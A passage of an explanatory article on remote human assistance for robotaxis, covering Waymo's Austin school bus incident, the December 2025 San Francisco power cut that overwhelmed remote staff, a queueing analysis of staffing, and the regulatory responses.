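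Markey's office found average one-way delays ranging from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds and treated this variation as a safety risk. That concern applies most directly to remote driving. When a car only needs advice, the wait for a free worker can matter far more than the connection's speed. Waymo says the average time from question to answer is "a matter of seconds" but gives no worst-case figure.

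### A wrong answer about a school bus

On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked whether the bus had active signals. According to the NTSB, a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then passed the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed.

All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice, and Markey's office argues that this incident casts doubt on that claim. Letting the car refuse advice works well when it can check the advice itself, as with the cyclist. In Austin, the car had asked about the same fact it needed to judge the answer. A second opinion might be worthwhile for such questions, since a wrong "no" could kill a child, while a wrong "yes" causes only a short delay.

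Markey's office also asked whether the worker lacked a US driving licence or saw outdated images over a slow connection. Both are fair questions, but the worker was in Michigan, so the case is poor evidence against using staff overseas. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, the self-driving safety specialist Philip Koopman expected the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months.

### When the car does not ask

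Waymo's remote staff do not watch the cars between requests, so a car has to detect a problem before a worker can help. A supervisor who watched continuously might notice a car heading into a closed road even if its software had detected nothing wrong.

Suppose a fleet meets 1,000 confusing lane closures. The cars request help with 980 of them and misread the other 20 with full confidence. If staff answer 98% of the requests correctly and the cars follow every answer, the cars mishandle about 20 closures because of bad advice and another 20 because they didn't request help. Training staff better could reduce the bad advice, but it wouldn't prevent errors at closures the staff never saw.

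Some recent school bus violations may be of this kind. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reported that Austin's school district had documented 19 violations and Atlanta's schools six. Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars in December 2025 to update their software. On 9 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, said it was reviewing whether the update had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo had said the update was complete. The review covers 2,895 cars. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March.

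The Albanian news site Albeu's *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë* (2026) also mentions a June recall over cars that entered closed roadworks, and says California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November after similar incidents. A car that mistakes a closed road for an open one won't ask remote staff whether to enter it.

Continuous watching would not prevent every collision. In January 2026, a Waymo car travelling at 17 miles an hour braked but hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. According to the NTSB, a remote worker then called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb. A person watching the video would have had very little time to prevent the collision.

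Having remote staff watch the cars would also take many more people. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 remote workers on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or roughly 43 cars each. Pilots in the FleetScape study lost track of individual drones when they had ten. If each worker watched five cars, Waymo would need at least 600 people on duty at a time.

Waymo could instead make its cars ask for help more often, so that fewer mistakes went unnoticed. It had done so at traffic signals that had lost power, and in San Francisco the extra requests overwhelmed the staff.

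### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. But they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go, and wait for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these checks as a precaution in its early days.

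Waymo (2026) gave this sequence to the California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates the state's robotaxi services:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| From noon | Signals began to fail, and the cars crossed without notable problems |
| About 15:00 | Waymo began recalling some cars because its own facilities had lost power |
| About 17:00 | Confirmation requests rose well above normal, answers slowed, and some cars stood waiting at junctions |
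| About 17:55 | Waymo suspended rides and began parking or recalling the rest of the fleet |
| Next day | Service resumed except where the power was still off |

Between noon and 23:00, 829 Waymo cars were in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that the company logged as needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself, and people had to retrieve the other cars. The total includes some stops caused by ordinary traffic, and one car could stop several times, but KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the city's transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both described more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis.

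Waymo points out that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day. This is good evidence that the cars could handle the junctions, but the figure could include cars that blocked a lane for ten minutes before crossing.

The delays affected emergency services. SFCTA reported that Waymo cars held up an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation. City dispatchers called Waymo's emergency hotline 31 times, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and one dispatcher waited 53 minutes for an answer.

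The cars also blocked each other. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noted that clearing such a jam could mean freeing certain cars first, which is difficult if remote assistance treats each car separately. For example, a remote worker helping the third car in a line can't get it moving until the two in front have moved.

A single stuck car is much easier to deal with. In March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance heading to a mass shooting in Austin. According to Waymo's account in Axios' *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026), a police officer talked to Waymo's staff, took over the car and drove it into a garage, all in under three minutes.

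### How a shared event overwhelms a sensible staffing level

A queue can grow this long in a hypothetical fleet of 800 cars with five remote workers. If each answer takes 30 seconds, the staff can give 10 answers a minute, or 600 an hour.

On a normal day, each car asks one question every two hours on average, independently of the other cars. Together they ask about 400 questions an hour, and random variation will rarely push the number above 460. The workers are busy two thirds of the time. If the time needed to answer varies as a standard queueing formula assumes, the average wait before a worker starts is 6 seconds.

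Then the power fails, and every moving car asks for confirmation once every 20 minutes. If all 800 cars kept moving, they would send 40 questions a minute, four times what the staff can answer. But waiting cars stand still and send no new questions, so the queue stops growing once 600 cars are waiting. The 200 still moving send 10 questions a minute, as many as the staff can answer. At that rate, each waiting car waits an hour for its answer.

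If N cars each drive for T minutes between questions and staff give m answers a minute, each car waits N/m − T minutes for an answer, as long as this number is well above zero. With 800 cars, 20 minutes of driving between questions and 10 answers a minute, the wait is 800/10 − 20 = 60 minutes.

| Situation | Cars moving | Cars waiting | Time from question to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day, 5 workers | 796 | 4 | 36 seconds |
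| Power cut, 5 workers | 200 | 600 | 60 minutes |
| Power cut, 10 workers | 400 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| Power cut, 5 workers, cars ask half as often | 400 | 400 | 40 minutes |
| Power cut, 5 workers, cars ask once every 100 minutes | 794 | 6 | 47 seconds |

Doubling the staff still leaves half the fleet stuck, and keeping nearly all the cars moving would take more than 20 workers. The company would have to pay these workers every day or find them within minutes, since about 240 cars would be waiting after the first ten minutes. Cutting questions by four fifths works just as well without new staff, provided the cars can cross safely without asking.

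The usual staffing level is enough only if cars need help independently of one another. When one car encounters strange traffic cones, for example, other cars are no more likely to need help. But a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help with the same problem at once, so the average from ordinary days is a poor guide to how many workers the company will need.

### What Waymo changed

Waymo mainly reduced the number of questions its cars ask remote staff. It can now mark a region as having a power cut, so cars there need fewer confirmations to cross junctions with dark signals. An internal alert also warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. In December, nearly an hour passed between the surge in these questions and the suspension of rides.

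Waymo representatives told a city hearing in March 2026 that the company had also improved staffing for major incidents, given its hotline staff more training and begun to rank problems by urgency. They would not say how many workers it had added. Fire and emergency officials wanted to send warnings to avoid an area straight to Waymo's software, but the company did not commit to that at the hearing.

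With fewer confirmations, people also have fewer chances to catch a mistake. During the power cut, police officers directed traffic by hand at some junctions, where treating the signal as a four-way stop could be wrong. The changes are specific to power cuts. An earthquake or a flood might lead vehicles across the whole fleet to ask for help with other problems, which a regional marker for dark signals would not solve.

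Koopman called the breakdown an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars (Fortune, 2025). That fits the late suspension of service, although the rule that made the cars ask for help and wait was part of their design. Zoox has a broader safeguard, according to its reply to Markey. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and will take robotaxis out of service if necessary, which would limit any surge in requests regardless of the cause.

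### Staffing figures and rules in 2026

The February figures of about 70 workers and more than 3,000 cars are averages for the whole service, but some workers can take only certain requests and some cars are off the road. About half the workers were in Arizona and Michigan, and half were in two cities in the Philippines. The ratio of about 43 cars per worker is hard to interpret without knowing how often each car requests help, which Waymo treats as a trade secret. If each request took 30 seconds and each car sent one every two hours, 43 cars would keep a worker busy for about 11 minutes an hour. If each car sent one every ten minutes, the worker would need more than two hours to answer an hour's requests.

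None of the seven companies told Markey how often their staff step in. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had also refused at a conference in January to give the California regulator its number of stopped cars. Waymo released the count of stops three weeks later.

Markey's office found no federal standards for remote assistance. The senator published its report on 31 March 2026 with a letter to NHTSA. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) described his concerns about safety, privacy and national security. A letter from the Office of Representative Buddy Carter (2026) had already urged the Transportation Department to investigate the use of staff abroad. Missy Cummings, whose MIT experiments tested supervisors of simulated drones, told Reuters that the power cut showed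 a need to regulate remote assistance (Insurance Journal, *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025).

Waymo bases its case on its safety record and the limited role of its staff. It reports 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million miles. Overseas workers need a Philippine driving licence and a clean record, and they study local US road rules. A team in the United States handles collisions and police. An outside auditor, TÜV SÜD, confirmed in 2025 that the programme followed the industry's own guidance. This evidence covers everyday driving and training, so it does not show that help will arrive during a city-wide emergency.

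The critics' focus on the Philippines also distracts from what went wrong in San Francisco. Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told the city hearing that the workers' location had no effect during the power cut, and the queue calculation supports him. A tenth of a second of extra delay is trivial compared with a wait of several minutes, and an extra worker in either country would have shortened the queue.

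From 1 July 2026, a 2024 California law, AB 1777, requires robotaxi companies to staff a phone line on which emergency crews can reach a person within 30 seconds. This should prevent another 53-minute wait on the phone, but the law does not limit how long a car may wait for remote staff to answer its request for help. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes could not move a stalled car even after a crew had reached them by phone.

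A built-in limit on how long the car waits for a response would address this more directly. Aurora says its trucks make a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway, if for any reason a remote worker does not respond. Waymo's cars can find a place to pull over if they lose contact with the staff, but on 20 December many were still connected and waiting for workers who were busy with other cars.
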